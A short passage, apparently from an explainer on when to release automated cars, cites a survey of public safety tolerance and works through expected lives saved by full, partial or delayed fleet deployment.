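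The public may want a larger margin. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Peng Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Regulators who waited for the hundredfold improvement would reject the automated fleet even without its shared failure, because it still has one-fifth as many separate deaths as the human-driven fleet.

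An operator can often choose a partial release instead of a full release or a delay. Suppose it runs half the planned cars for a year while it works on shared failures. It keeps half of the everyday benefit, or 2 lives, and a failure that year reaches half as many cars, so the worst case is 50 deaths instead of 100. If the chance of such a failure stays at 1%, the smaller fleet saves 1.5 fewer expected lives than a full release, while a complete delay saves 3 fewer.
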